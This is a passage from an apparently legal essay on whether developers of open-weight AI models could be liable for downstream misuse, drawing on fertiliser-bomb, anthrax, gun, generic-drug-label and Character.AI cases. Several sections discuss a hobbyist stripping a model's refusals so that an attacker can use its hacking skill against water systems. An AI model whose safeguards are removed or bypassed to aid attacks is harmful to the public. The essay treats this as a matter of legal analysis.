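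Under both of the state laws that might have applied, the judges relied mainly on the fact that the bombers had altered the fertiliser. New Jersey can hold a manufacturer liable for an alteration that was "objectively" foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable manufacturer would have anticipated it from the industry's general experience. The judges thought that, given one old accident, one American bombing and scattered attacks abroad, the World Trade Center bomb had been only a remote possibility. They set aside the companies' own awareness of those attacks because the test was objective. This is hard to accept, since earlier bombings are the obvious evidence of what a reasonable manufacturer would have anticipated. The judges also said that a duty depends on fairness as well as foreseeability, and fairness seems to have been the real ground of the decision.

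New York law was simpler and harder on the victims. A manufacturer had no duty to prevent a danger caused by a substantial alteration after the sale, even if the alteration was foreseeable. Roth cited a case in which someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. The maker had no duty to design its product to prevent criminal tampering, even though another poisoner had done the same thing four years before and it could have switched to solid caplets.

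The Port Authority also argued that the companies should have warned their dealers to check what buyers wanted the fertiliser for. The judges found no case supporting this duty and doubted that a warning would have stopped such determined terrorists.

Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people in April 1995, made more damaging allegations against the manufacturer, ICI Explosives. They alleged that ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate, which absorbs fuel oil well, as fertiliser, and that the bombers had bought it under an alias from a farm cooperative in Kansas. They also alleged that ICI staff had helped run a trade symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker talked about driving a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town.

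In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), Judge David Russell of the US District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed the suit. Under Oklahoma law, a later act is a superseding cause if it is independent of the first party's act, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell held that selling the chemical might have made the bombing easier but did not invite it. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen a terrorist somewhere in the United States making a bomb from its product, but thought this too general to make the bombing reasonably foreseeable.

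He even counted the alleged mislabelling in ICI's favour, because people who buy sacks marked as fertiliser from a farm cooperative are usually farmers, so ICI had little reason to expect bombers. By that reasoning, a company that labelled its explosive honestly might have been in more trouble. The same logic would be bad for AI safety research. If Company A publishes tests showing that its model can break into networks, the families can use them as proof that the harm was foreseeable, while a competitor that never ran the tests can say it didn't know.

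The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma, affirmed Russell's decision in 1998. It also rejected the product claim because, according to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, the product was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer.

William Hoeveler, one of the judges in the World Trade Center case, agreed with the result but wrote that both decisions rested on a "slender and temporal reed", namely that nobody could have foreseen the crime. He thought that further experience, together with manufacturers' failure to use available safeguards, might eventually create a duty. A manufacturer sued over a fertiliser bomb today could hardly call such an attack a remote possibility, though under New York law that might make no difference.

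### Anthrax

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to several addresses in the eastern United States. Robert Stevens, who worked for the publisher American Media in Boca Raton, Florida, inhaled spores and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government, alleging that the strain came from the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and that samples of anthrax, Ebola virus and hantavirus had been missing from the laboratory since 1992. She also sued Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that it had not checked the backgrounds of people it hired to work with anthrax.

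The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and had no control over an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, asked the Supreme Court of Florida whether a laboratory handling such materials owes the public reasonable care to keep them from being intercepted. In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Florida court answered yes by four votes to one.

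In Florida, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily has to act with reasonable care, and the duty grows with the risk. The majority treated the laboratories as having done something dangerous by keeping and handling anthrax, rather than as having merely failed to protect Stevens. It quoted a textbook's comparison with a train crew that doesn't blow the whistle. Because the crew is running the train, the law treats its silence as bad driving rather than inaction. The trial judge, whose analysis the majority adopted, had also relied on a case about a British tourist whom criminals attacked in Miami. Her hire car's number plates marked it as a rental, and a Florida appeals court allowed her to sue the hire company for exposing her to thieves who looked for such plates.

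The majority also stressed that the public could do almost nothing to protect itself once the anthrax was loose. It treated the difficulty of measuring the risk as a reason to let the claim proceed. That reasoning would help the families in a suit over model weights, because the developer is likely to argue that nobody can say how dangerous its model was.

Justice Charles Wells, dissenting, thought the court should have applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. But he would have limited that liability to people the laboratories should have recognised as likely to be harmed, and he did not think that included the general public.

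The court ruled only that there was a duty. Maureen Stevens still had to prove where the spores came from and that better security would have kept them from the killer. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a Fort Detrick scientist with authorised access to anthrax, so locks and guards might not have stopped him. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault, so no court has held a laboratory liable for what somebody did with its anthrax.

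The comparison is closest when someone steals a developer's weights. It would be odd, though, if a developer could breach a duty to the public by storing weights carelessly but not by deliberately publishing the same weights.

### Guns and nightclubs

The families might also claim that Company A aided the attacker, which requires proof of much more than carelessness. The US Supreme Court has explained this standard in two recent unanimous decisions.

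*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, one of the 39 people killed, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an attack. They said the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and that their recommendation algorithms had spread its videos.

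Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding a wrong means consciously and culpably taking part in it. A court weighs how much the defendant knew together with how much it helped, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. Islamic State members had opened accounts like everyone else, and the algorithms matched all sorts of material with users who seemed likely to watch it. The companies could have removed more of the group's accounts, but failing to do so was inaction, and nothing connected their services to this particular attack.

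Thomas left room for other cases, including those where goods are so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group could itself amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. He cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a company had posted a small-town doctor more morphine than any lawful practice could have used. The Court inferred from the amounts, and from the company's efforts to sell him more, that it had joined his illegal business.

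In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons trafficked across the border to drug cartels. A 2005 federal law protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse, but not when a company causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico therefore argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales to traffickers. It alleged that they kept supplying those dealers, refused to impose controls on them, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members, including a pistol bearing the name of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

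Justice Elena Kagan held that this was not enough, because a person who aids a crime must want it to succeed and act to bring that about. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with. It also said that most of the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers. Failing to police the dealers showed indifference at most, and guns with Spanish names also appeal to many law-abiding customers. Kagan did not decide whether the chain from factory to cartel was too long for proximate cause.

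Company A would almost certainly defeat an aiding and abetting claim, since it trained its model to refuse to help attackers and knew nothing of this attacker. But Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because a 2005 law barred ordinary negligence suits against gun makers, and AI developers have no equivalent protection. Company A's lawyers would still quote both opinions for the old principle that merchants aren't responsible for crimes merely because they know some customers will commit them. A negligence court could reasonably reply that this principle concerns who counts as an accomplice, and that the Florida laboratories owed a duty of care without being accomplices.

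### A general model and a hacking model

The facts that separated these cases do not all support the same conclusion about AI, and their implications vary by model. Suppose another developer posts the weights of a general model that writes, translates and does some programming, but adds little to what an ordinary hacker can already do. Company A's model, by contrast, was specially trained to find security holes.

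Nearly everyone who buys fertiliser wants to grow something, and a court would probably view users of the general model the same way. Research on anthrax is useful too, but few people need to handle anthrax, and they can do it inside a laboratory. So for Company A's model, the question is which lawful users need the weights themselves. A hospital checking its own network may manage with access through an interface, but a security team that can't send its code to an outside company may need the weights.

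Roth's opinion depended on the fertiliser being harmless until somebody mixed it with something else, whereas anthrax can kill as it is. The general model is closer to fertiliser, since an attacker would have to supply most of what made an attack work, but Company A's model is closer to anthrax because it is already good at the dangerous part.

Danger alone may not be enough, however. Victims of a 1993 shooting on a Long Island commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's Black Talon bullets, which were designed to expand inside the body, but New York law gave them no remedy. The bullets had worked as their maker intended. Ammunition makers can argue that wounding people is sometimes lawful, as in self-defence, and Company A can make a similar argument about breaking into networks, which security testers do every day with the owners' permission.

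The alteration defence is strong for the general model, because whoever teaches it to find security holes adds what makes it dangerous, as the bombers did by mixing fuel oil into fertiliser. The hobbyist, by contrast, only removed the refusals from a model that already had the skill. A court could check this by testing the hobbyist's copy and the original, with its refusals bypassed, on the same hacking tasks. If they did about equally well, the skill came from Company A.

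Removing a model's refusals is more like removing the guard from a machine than mixing a bomb. Roth distinguished cases about missing guards because they concerned finished products whose buyers had removed a safety device. In New Jersey, a manufacturer can be liable for a removal that it should have foreseen. Even then, the victim can lose on causation, as happened in a case about a space heater whose buyer had removed the safety valves.

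New York's leading case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which a worker was hurt after the employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine. The manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change. The state's courts have since made exceptions, including one for a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when the alteration defeats a claim that the design was defective. The forklift case seems the better comparison for open weights, because developers commonly advertise that users can modify them.

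Courts consider the independent people between a supplier and a crime, not simply the number of steps. ICI's fertiliser passed through a wholesaler and the Kansas cooperative, and a gun that reaches a cartel has usually passed through a distributor, a dealer and a trafficker. Dealers have legal duties of their own, and the manufacturer rarely sees the final customer. Company A posts its file straight to the public. The hobbyist stands between Company A and the attacker, but he has no licence to lose, and the attacker could have downloaded the original and stripped it himself. The route from the general model is longer because the attacker also has to find or build the missing skill, and the route from a paper is longer still.

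The judges in the fertiliser cases never weighed the benefit of Porter's additive against its cost, because the claims failed before that stage. Where a court finds a duty, failure to take a cheap precaution is some of the best evidence of carelessness. The developer of the general model might have a precaution like Porter's additive, since it can leave specialised material on weapons out of the training data with little effect on most users. Company A can't do the same with material on security holes, because its model is meant to find them. Its remaining precautions are limits on who gets access to the model and when. Company A would argue, as the fertiliser companies did about warnings, that a determined attacker would have found another way.

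### What copying changes

Fertiliser gets used up, so when Peru banned sales, the existing stock could only shrink, and when European governments required a safer formula, later harvests used the safer product. Running a model does not use up its weights. Someone with a single copy can run as many attacks as their hardware allows, and can make a thousand more copies in an afternoon.

Large orders can also alert a seller. The Oklahoma City bombers needed a truckload of ammonium nitrate and had to buy it in person, and the Supreme Court relied on large orders as evidence in the morphine case. An attacker needs only one download of a paper or a model's weights, and it looks the same as a student's.

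Stolen anthrax is a closer analogy to released model weights, because a thief can grow more from a sample. The FBI believed that the letter-writer had grown spores from a flask at Fort Detrick. But growing and drying spores takes training and equipment that copying a file does not.

Company A's release is available to everyone, so the company treats criminals no differently from anyone else. In *Taamneh*, this kind of neutrality helped the defendants because it suggested that they had no wish to assist terrorists in particular. Under the Florida court's reasoning, the same neutrality could count against Company A because it widens the zone of risk to include people who cannot protect themselves.

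Gun manufacturers can stop supplying a bad dealer and social media companies can close an account, so both can be judged on how they respond to what they learn. Company A can do neither after the upload, so a court would have to judge its care almost entirely by what it did before. Hoeveler expected manufacturers' duties to grow with experience, and with fertiliser they could, because manufacturers can improve later batches. If courts recognised a duty only after the first disaster, it would cover Company A's next model, but copies of the old one would still work.

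## Copied drug labels and Google's part in Character.AI

The fertiliser and gun companies made the products that did the damage. Researchers who publish a paper have not made such a product, and a developer can argue much the same when somebody else turns its work into a new product. Plaintiffs have tried to hold originators like these liable in two settings. In the market for generic drugs, a company that wrote a warning label may face suits over pills that a competitor sold. In the other, Google was sued over a chatbot made by a start-up that two engineers had left Google to found. Neither setting involved a criminal, so the courts could concentrate on how far originators are responsible when other people copy or build on their work.

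### A label that others must copy

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve both a new drug and its label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and what harm it can do. Since 1984 other companies have been able to sell the same drug as a generic, usually once the patent runs out, without repeating the clinical trials. In return they must copy the brand-name company's label. If evidence of a new danger appears, the brand-name company can add a warning without waiting for the FDA's approval, but a generic company can only ask the FDA for a change.

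In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims against brand-name drug companies over inadequate warnings. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, it barred the same claims against generic companies because federal law stops them from improving the label. Pharmacists dispense a generic about 94 per cent of the time when one exists. So most people hurt by a missing warning took a pill from a company they can't sue, and they have a claim only if the brand-name company is liable for a pill it neither made nor sold.

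In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeals court held that a brand-name drug company's duty of care covers patients whose doctors foreseeably rely on its product information, even if the pharmacist fills the prescription with a generic. In *Am I My Generic Brother's Keeper?*, Phelps (2008) called the decision remarkable. Elizabeth Conte had taken generic metoclopramide for acid reflux and developed a neurological disorder. She argued that Wyeth, which sold the drug as Reglan, should have warned doctors against prescribing it for long periods. The court let her claim against Wyeth go ahead because a jury might find that her doctor had relied on Wyeth's information. Her claims against three generic companies failed because she couldn't show that her doctor had relied on any information from them.

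The Supreme Court of California declined to review *Conte*, but took up the question in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). The plaintiffs were twins whose mother had taken generic terbutaline in 2007 to delay premature labour. Terbutaline is an asthma drug, which Novartis sold as Brethine until December 2001. The FDA never approved it for delaying labour, but by 2001 nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for that purpose. A neurologist diagnosed both children with autism shortly before they turned five. The family said that years of studies in rats and people had shown signs of danger to the fetal brain, and that Novartis should have added a warning. Because Novartis was trying to end the case at the outset, the judges assumed the family's allegations were true and decided only whether the company owed the twins a duty of care.

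In California everyone owes reasonable care unless there are strong policy reasons for an exception, and the most important factor is whether the harm was foreseeable. The judges thought the harm was plainly foreseeable because a brand-name company knows "to a legal certainty" that generic companies will repeat any gap in its label. Novartis was also the only company that could have corrected the label on its own authority.

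The judges then reasoned that a duty would give the brand-name company a reason to keep its label up to date after generics arrive. Its sales may collapse at that point, removing its commercial reason to do so, but it would still face the threat of suits from people who took the generic. The duty would add no burden, because federal law already required the company to keep the label accurate, and a single accurate label protects everyone. The judges also thought this obligation was fair in exchange for the monopoly that federal law had given the company.

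Novartis objected that it would end up insuring the whole market, including sales it earned nothing from. The court replied that a brand-name company would not be liable for a generic that was badly made, that carried a different label, or that its maker promoted for uses the label didn't support. Novartis also predicted that companies would pull old drugs from the market and develop fewer new ones. The court pointed out that Novartis had no evidence that withdrawals had sped up in the nine years since *Conte*, or that innovation had declined in the 21 years since *Carlin*, a ruling that had made drug companies strictly liable for failing to warn of known or knowable risks.

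In 2013 the FDA proposed changing the rules on copying so that generic companies could strengthen their own labels. The court said in a footnote that such a change could justify reconsidering the brand-name company's duty. The FDA dropped the proposal in 2018.

### A label that the next owner could have changed

All seven judges agreed about generics, but they split four to three on whether Novartis could be liable after selling its rights in the drug, as the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings explained in *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*. Novartis had sold its rights in Brethine to aaiPharma six years before the twins' mother took the drug. aaiPharma had to keep a label at least as strong as the old one, but it was free to add warnings and didn't.

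The majority held that the sale did not end Novartis's responsibility for gaps it had left. It thought a new owner might well assume that the previous one had done the research, particularly if the previous one had more money and expertise. A new owner might also fear losing sales, as Novartis allegedly had. Both can make a label "stickier" than is good for patients. Novartis said it had no control over the label by 2007, but the majority focused on the years when it did. Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports the dissent's warning that the ruling would expose companies to "liability in perpetuity".

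The dissenters fairly pointed out that people are normally entitled to assume that others will obey the law, and that aaiPharma had the same legal duty to warn as Novartis before it. The majority answered that a company that has neglected a duty has little reason to assume its successor will do better.

### The courts that refuse

Agneshwar and Wiesner wrote in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018) that nearly every court to consider either kind of liability had rejected it. Faegre Drinker's *Brand-Name Manufacturers Could Be Liable for Generic Drug Injuries* (2018) counted four states in the minority: California, Vermont, Illinois and Massachusetts. Alabama's Supreme Court had joined the minority in 2014, but the state legislature overturned its decision a year later.

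The leading case refusing to hold a brand-name drug company responsible for harm from a generic copy is *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994). A doctor prescribed the brand-name antihistamine Phenergan for a six-week-old baby with colic, a pharmacist substituted the generic, promethazine, and the baby died. The Fourth Circuit held that the parents were really bringing a product liability claim, which they could bring only against the company that made the product. It also thought that holding the brand-name company responsible would stretch foreseeability too far. But the judges assumed that a generic company could add its own warnings and be held liable if it didn't, which the 2011 Supreme Court decision showed was wrong.

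The FDA did not change promethazine's label to advise against giving the drug to children under two until 2000, and did not give that advice its strongest form of warning until 2004. The Supreme Court of California blamed *Foster* for the delay, but the dates alone don't show that *Foster* caused it.

Many of the other refusals come from federal judges who were predicting what a state's own courts would do, and federal judges are wary of extending state law. One appeals court made that prediction for 16 states in a single 2014 decision. The minority has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since Vermont and Illinois are on the list because of predictions by federal trial judges. But state courts have refused too. West Virginia's highest court rejected this kind of liability in 2018, after the Fourth Circuit referred the question to it in 2017.

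Massachusetts took a middle course in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018), in which a man sued Merck over side effects of a generic version of its drug finasteride. The state's highest court ruled that he could not sue for ordinary negligence but could sue for recklessness, according to Justia's *Rafferty v. Merck & Co., Inc*. A brand-name company that controls a generic's label must not act "in reckless disregard of an unreasonable risk of death or grave bodily injury", according to the ruling as quoted in Mintz's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Allows Innovator Liability Claims to Proceed* (2018). Cambridge Day's *Cambridge man's case against a drug giant changes landscape* (2018) reports the court's example of a company that learns its drug is repeatedly killing people and still gives no warning. The judges acknowledged that no other court had set the limit at recklessness.

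Under *Rafferty*, an originator isn't liable for every careless mistake that spreads through products it earns nothing from, but it can't stay silent when it knows people are dying. This rule would suit AI quite well in some ways, because developers often can't say how dangerous a model is, and a jury looking back after a disaster will tend to think they should have known. The rule would be much harder on a developer whose own tests had shown a serious danger. The Massachusetts duty also rests on control of the label, so a court would have to decide what an AI developer controls before it could apply the rule to AI.

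### Parts and finished products

A plaintiff can also argue that the originator supplied a part of the finished product. Suppose one company makes bolts, another uses them in a ladder, and the ladder collapses. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, which Florida's courts have followed, the bolt maker can be held liable if the bolt was defective and the defect caused the fall. It can also be held liable for a sound bolt if it took a substantial part in fitting the bolt into the ladder's design and the way the bolt fitted made the ladder dangerous. Otherwise it is not liable, because it can hardly check every design that uses its bolts.

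Working with the customer does not always count as taking a substantial part. In 2006 a federal judge in Florida ruled for a company that had designed car seats with Saturn, which used them in its 1995 cars. He reasoned that suppliers design most parts to work inside something else.

*O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) involved the reverse situation, in which the danger came from other companies' parts in the defendants' products. A sailor developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued companies that had made valves and pumps for warships, although the asbestos he breathed came from replacement parts that others had made and sold. The family argued that the defendants could foresee that the navy would fit new asbestos parts.

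The Supreme Court of California rejected the claim. The sailor had started working near the equipment more than 20 years after it was installed, and he fell ill about 40 years after that. The valve and pump makers had no control over the safety of other companies' parts, and their designs did not depend on asbestos. A company is liable for harm from another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it played a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination.

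Five years later, in *T.H.*, the same court explained why Novartis couldn't rely on *O'Neil*. Its main reason was that Novartis controlled the wording of the generic label, while the valve makers had no control over the replacement parts. The US Supreme Court was somewhat more willing to find a duty to warn in *DeVries*, the maritime asbestos case that Sharkey relies on.

So even in California, where foreseeability counts for more than in most states, a developer isn't liable merely because it could foresee what others would add to its model. If the hobbyist had taught Company A's model to attack water systems from scratch, *O'Neil* would be one of the company's best cases. It helps much less if he only removed the refusals, because the skill then came from Company A's own model, which arguably contributed substantially to the harm.

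### From Google to Character.AI

A court first applied the component-parts rule to a language model in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and he became deeply attached to one of the chatbots. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

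The facts about Google come from Garcia's complaint, as set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a conversational model named LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google still encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology.

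Character.AI's founders began working on their start-up while still at Google, left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia alleged that Google staff had invented and first built its underlying model. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's model, and it rehired the founders and several key employees. Shazeer became a vice-president at Google DeepMind and a co-lead of its Gemini models, Futurism reported.

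According to Garcia, the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules without risking Google's brand, and Google later took back what it wanted and left a shell. Google disputes this. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

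### What the judge let proceed

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Like the judges in the fertiliser cases, she had to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. She let every claim continue except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks.

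Conway began her ruling on component parts by saying that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to the LaMDA technology Google had made public. She relied on a drug-label case from her own court, *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), which is separate from the Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine*. The plaintiff had argued that brand-name companies supplied generic companies with a component, the text of the label. The judge disagreed, saying that a label doesn't become a component simply because a generic company "chose" to copy it. Generic companies had no choice, as the Supreme Court confirmed the next year. The reasoning fits AI research better than it fitted drugs, because a developer can choose whether to adopt a published method.

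But Garcia had alleged more than the use of public knowledge. She said that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, that the product ran on Google's architecture, and that it could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway held that these allegations were enough to suggest that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia said the defect was how human the characters seemed, which had led her son to put too much trust in what they said.

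Supplying chips looks like weak evidence of taking part in integration. A product may depend on rented computers that don't shape its design, much as a factory depends on an electricity company. If Google engineers had helped adapt LaMDA to play characters, that would have been much closer to integrating a component into a product. Garcia might have found evidence of that, but Conway drew her conclusion largely from the cloud contract.

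The second claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Florida law requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just that the defendant should have known, and substantial help in committing it. Conway found that the allegations about internal Google reports on LaMDA's dangers were enough to allege knowledge, since Garcia said that Character.AI was built on that model. The law professor Eric Goldman was unconvinced. He wrote in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problem after 2021, and that evidence of this could change the result later in the case.

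On the question of substantial help, Conway had to distinguish *Taamneh*, the Islamic State case, in which the social media companies treated the terrorists like any other users. She thought Google's services were different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs. About two weeks later the Supreme Court decided the Mexican gun case, in which it required that an accomplice want the wrong to succeed. That decision interpreted a federal statute and did not bind a court applying Florida tort law, but Google would surely have cited it.

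Conway also held that the defendants owed a duty of care, using the "zone of risk" test that the Florida Supreme Court had applied to the anthrax laboratories. She reasoned that they had released Character.AI to the public and could control the risk. That describes the start-up, but Google had not released the app, and she did not consider its position separately. The order is therefore poor authority for a general duty on originators.

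On 7 January 2026 a filing announced that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. No court tested Garcia's claims further, and she never had to prove that anything Google built was inside the app.

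Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone with a new claim over the app now has a strong reason to look for a richer defendant further back in its development.

### When nobody has to copy

No law obliges anyone to use a published training method or build on a particular model. A downstream developer can test what it takes, change it or choose something else. This removes both the certainty of copying on which the Supreme Court of California relied and the legal gap that made the drug cases so sympathetic. Patients who took a generic had no claim against its maker, however rich it was, whereas Company A's families have a claim against the hobbyist, although he can't pay it.

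A plaintiff's lawyer could reply that *Conte* never depended on compulsion. It was decided before the U.S. Supreme Court settled what generic companies had to copy, and it turned on whether the doctor relied on Wyeth's information. The decision rests on an ordinary rule of tort law, section 311 of the Second Restatement, under which someone who carelessly gives false information may be liable for physical harm to third parties they should have expected to be in danger. The Supreme Court of California had applied that rule to a school district whose glowing reference helped a former employee get a job at another school, where he molested a student. An earlier appeals court had allowed a similar claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* over the magazine's seal of approval on a pair of shoes. In both cases, the people who relied on the endorsement were free to ignore it.

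On this view, Company A would be most exposed to liability for what it said about its work. Suppose it published a paper claiming that models trained its way keep their safeguards after fine-tuning, although its own tests had shown otherwise, and a hospital relied on that claim when it adapted the model for patients. Those patients would have a reasonable argument under California law. The free-speech defence would also be weaker, because they would be suing over a careless false statement rather than the publication of true but dangerous information.

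The families in the water-system case can't use this argument, since nobody was misled. A drug warning works because the doctor who reads it wants to protect the patient. A warning that the model can break into networks won't discourage someone who downloaded it for that purpose, and the people drinking the water never see it. The label cases are useful mainly for accidents where everyone in the chain meant well, like the university's faulty diagnostic tool in Ramakrishnan's example.

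For weights, the closer precedent is the split decision about aaiPharma, which could have improved the drug's label but did not. A small company that adapts a large laboratory's model is in a similar position. It is free to look for hidden flaws, but it usually has less knowledge and money than the laboratory, and it has good reason to assume that the laboratory has already checked. It will probably pass on any flaws it inherits. A group that follows a published method is less likely to pass on flaws, because it has to collect its own data, train its own model and make many other decisions itself.

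The majority's answer to Novartis's argument that it had lost control would also help people suing over open weights. Company A can't alter its model after the upload, but it had complete control beforehand, and the California court would look at its conduct from that period. Company A would reply that the aaiPharma ruling was decided by a single vote and concerned a market in which regulators had fixed both the drug and the minimum content of its label.

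A duty would also demand much more of researchers than it did of Novartis, which already had to keep its label accurate and so needed no new precautions to answer for generics. Researchers have no general obligation to work out how strangers might use their papers, and imposing one would put a heavy burden on an activity that most people consider valuable. California judges refuse to recognise a duty when an activity is so useful, and preventing the injuries so burdensome, that liability would do more harm than good. A paper on a general training method seems a strong candidate for that exception, while the weights of a specialised hacking model are a weaker one because testing them before release is much more manageable.

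### Google and the author of a paper

Garcia had an easier case against Google than she would have had against a paper's author because she could point to Google's years-long relationship with Character.AI. The same two engineers worked on the technology at Google, then at the start-up, and later returned to Google. An author usually doesn't know who has used a paper, let alone supply them with chips, lend them money or license what they build.

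The alleged 2021 refusal also gave Garcia evidence of Google's state of mind. She could argue that Google had judged this particular technology unsafe for the public and then helped someone else release it. An author may know generally that a method could be misused, but Conway's test requires actual knowledge of a particular wrong. The refusal was probably the right decision at the time, and it hurt Google only because of what the company did afterwards. A laboratory that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore be very careful about investing in a start-up that offers something similar.

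A developer that posts weights falls somewhere between Google and the author. A derivative model contains the original developer's weights, most of them little changed, so calling those weights a component is much more natural than calling an idea one. Conway's remark about public technology concerned know-how, and applying it to a file copied into the product would be a stretch. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, contains none of the original weights, so the argument that the original is a component is weaker.

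Even if weights are a component, posting them on a website does not mean Company A took part in integrating them. The families would have to use the first branch of the rule and show that the model was defective when the company released it, perhaps because its refusals were so easy to remove. They would also have to show that a free download counts as distributing a product, and proposed liability rules differ on that.

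The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid working with the people who use their models. A laboratory that helps downstream developers test their versions, or adapts safeguards for them, is taking part in integration and learning about dangers, and both could count against it in court. It would be harder to sue if it posted the weights and never spoke to anyone who used them. A court could reduce this problem by treating help with safety as evidence of reasonable care. Conway did not have to consider this, because nobody claimed that Google had been trying to make Character.AI safer.

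## Identifying the model behind a harm: ChatBIT and the Hugging Face intrusion

Megan Garcia knew which app her son had used, so she could find out who had built it. The families in the water-system case start with only a failed system and perhaps some computer logs. Before they can argue duty or proximate cause, they have to show that the attacker was using a copy of Company A's model. Two recent episodes suggest that this is very hard unless someone volunteers which model was used.

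### A model whose makers named its parent

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Reuters based its story on a June paper by six researchers, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Two of their three institutions belonged to the People's Liberation Army's main research body. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. The Reuters report, as reprinted in Pakistan Today, describes ChatBIT as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and informing operational decisions.

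SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) noted that Meta's licence forbade military use. Accounts of Meta's reply differ. The Decoder reported that Meta called military use a breach of its terms, while Mobile World Live reported that Meta rejected the claim that the chatbots had military applications. Meta could perhaps have sued the researchers for breaking the licence, but it couldn't stop them from using the model, because they were running their own copy.

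The licence wouldn't help a victim much either, except as evidence that Meta had foreseen military use. Fortune (2024) pointed out that within days of the Reuters story, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama in much the same way. The new policy covered cybersecurity and intelligence work, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. After that, Meta could hardly argue that the use of Llama for intelligence was unforeseeable.

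The public knows that ChatBIT used Llama only because the researchers disclosed it in writing. They wanted academic credit, a reason for disclosure that someone planning an attack would not have. Even with this disclosure, the version of Llama is uncertain. Most copies of the Reuters story name Llama 13B, but the Ghanaian Times copy, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, names Llama 2 13B. A court enforcing the licence would need to know which it was.

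### A victim that could not name the model

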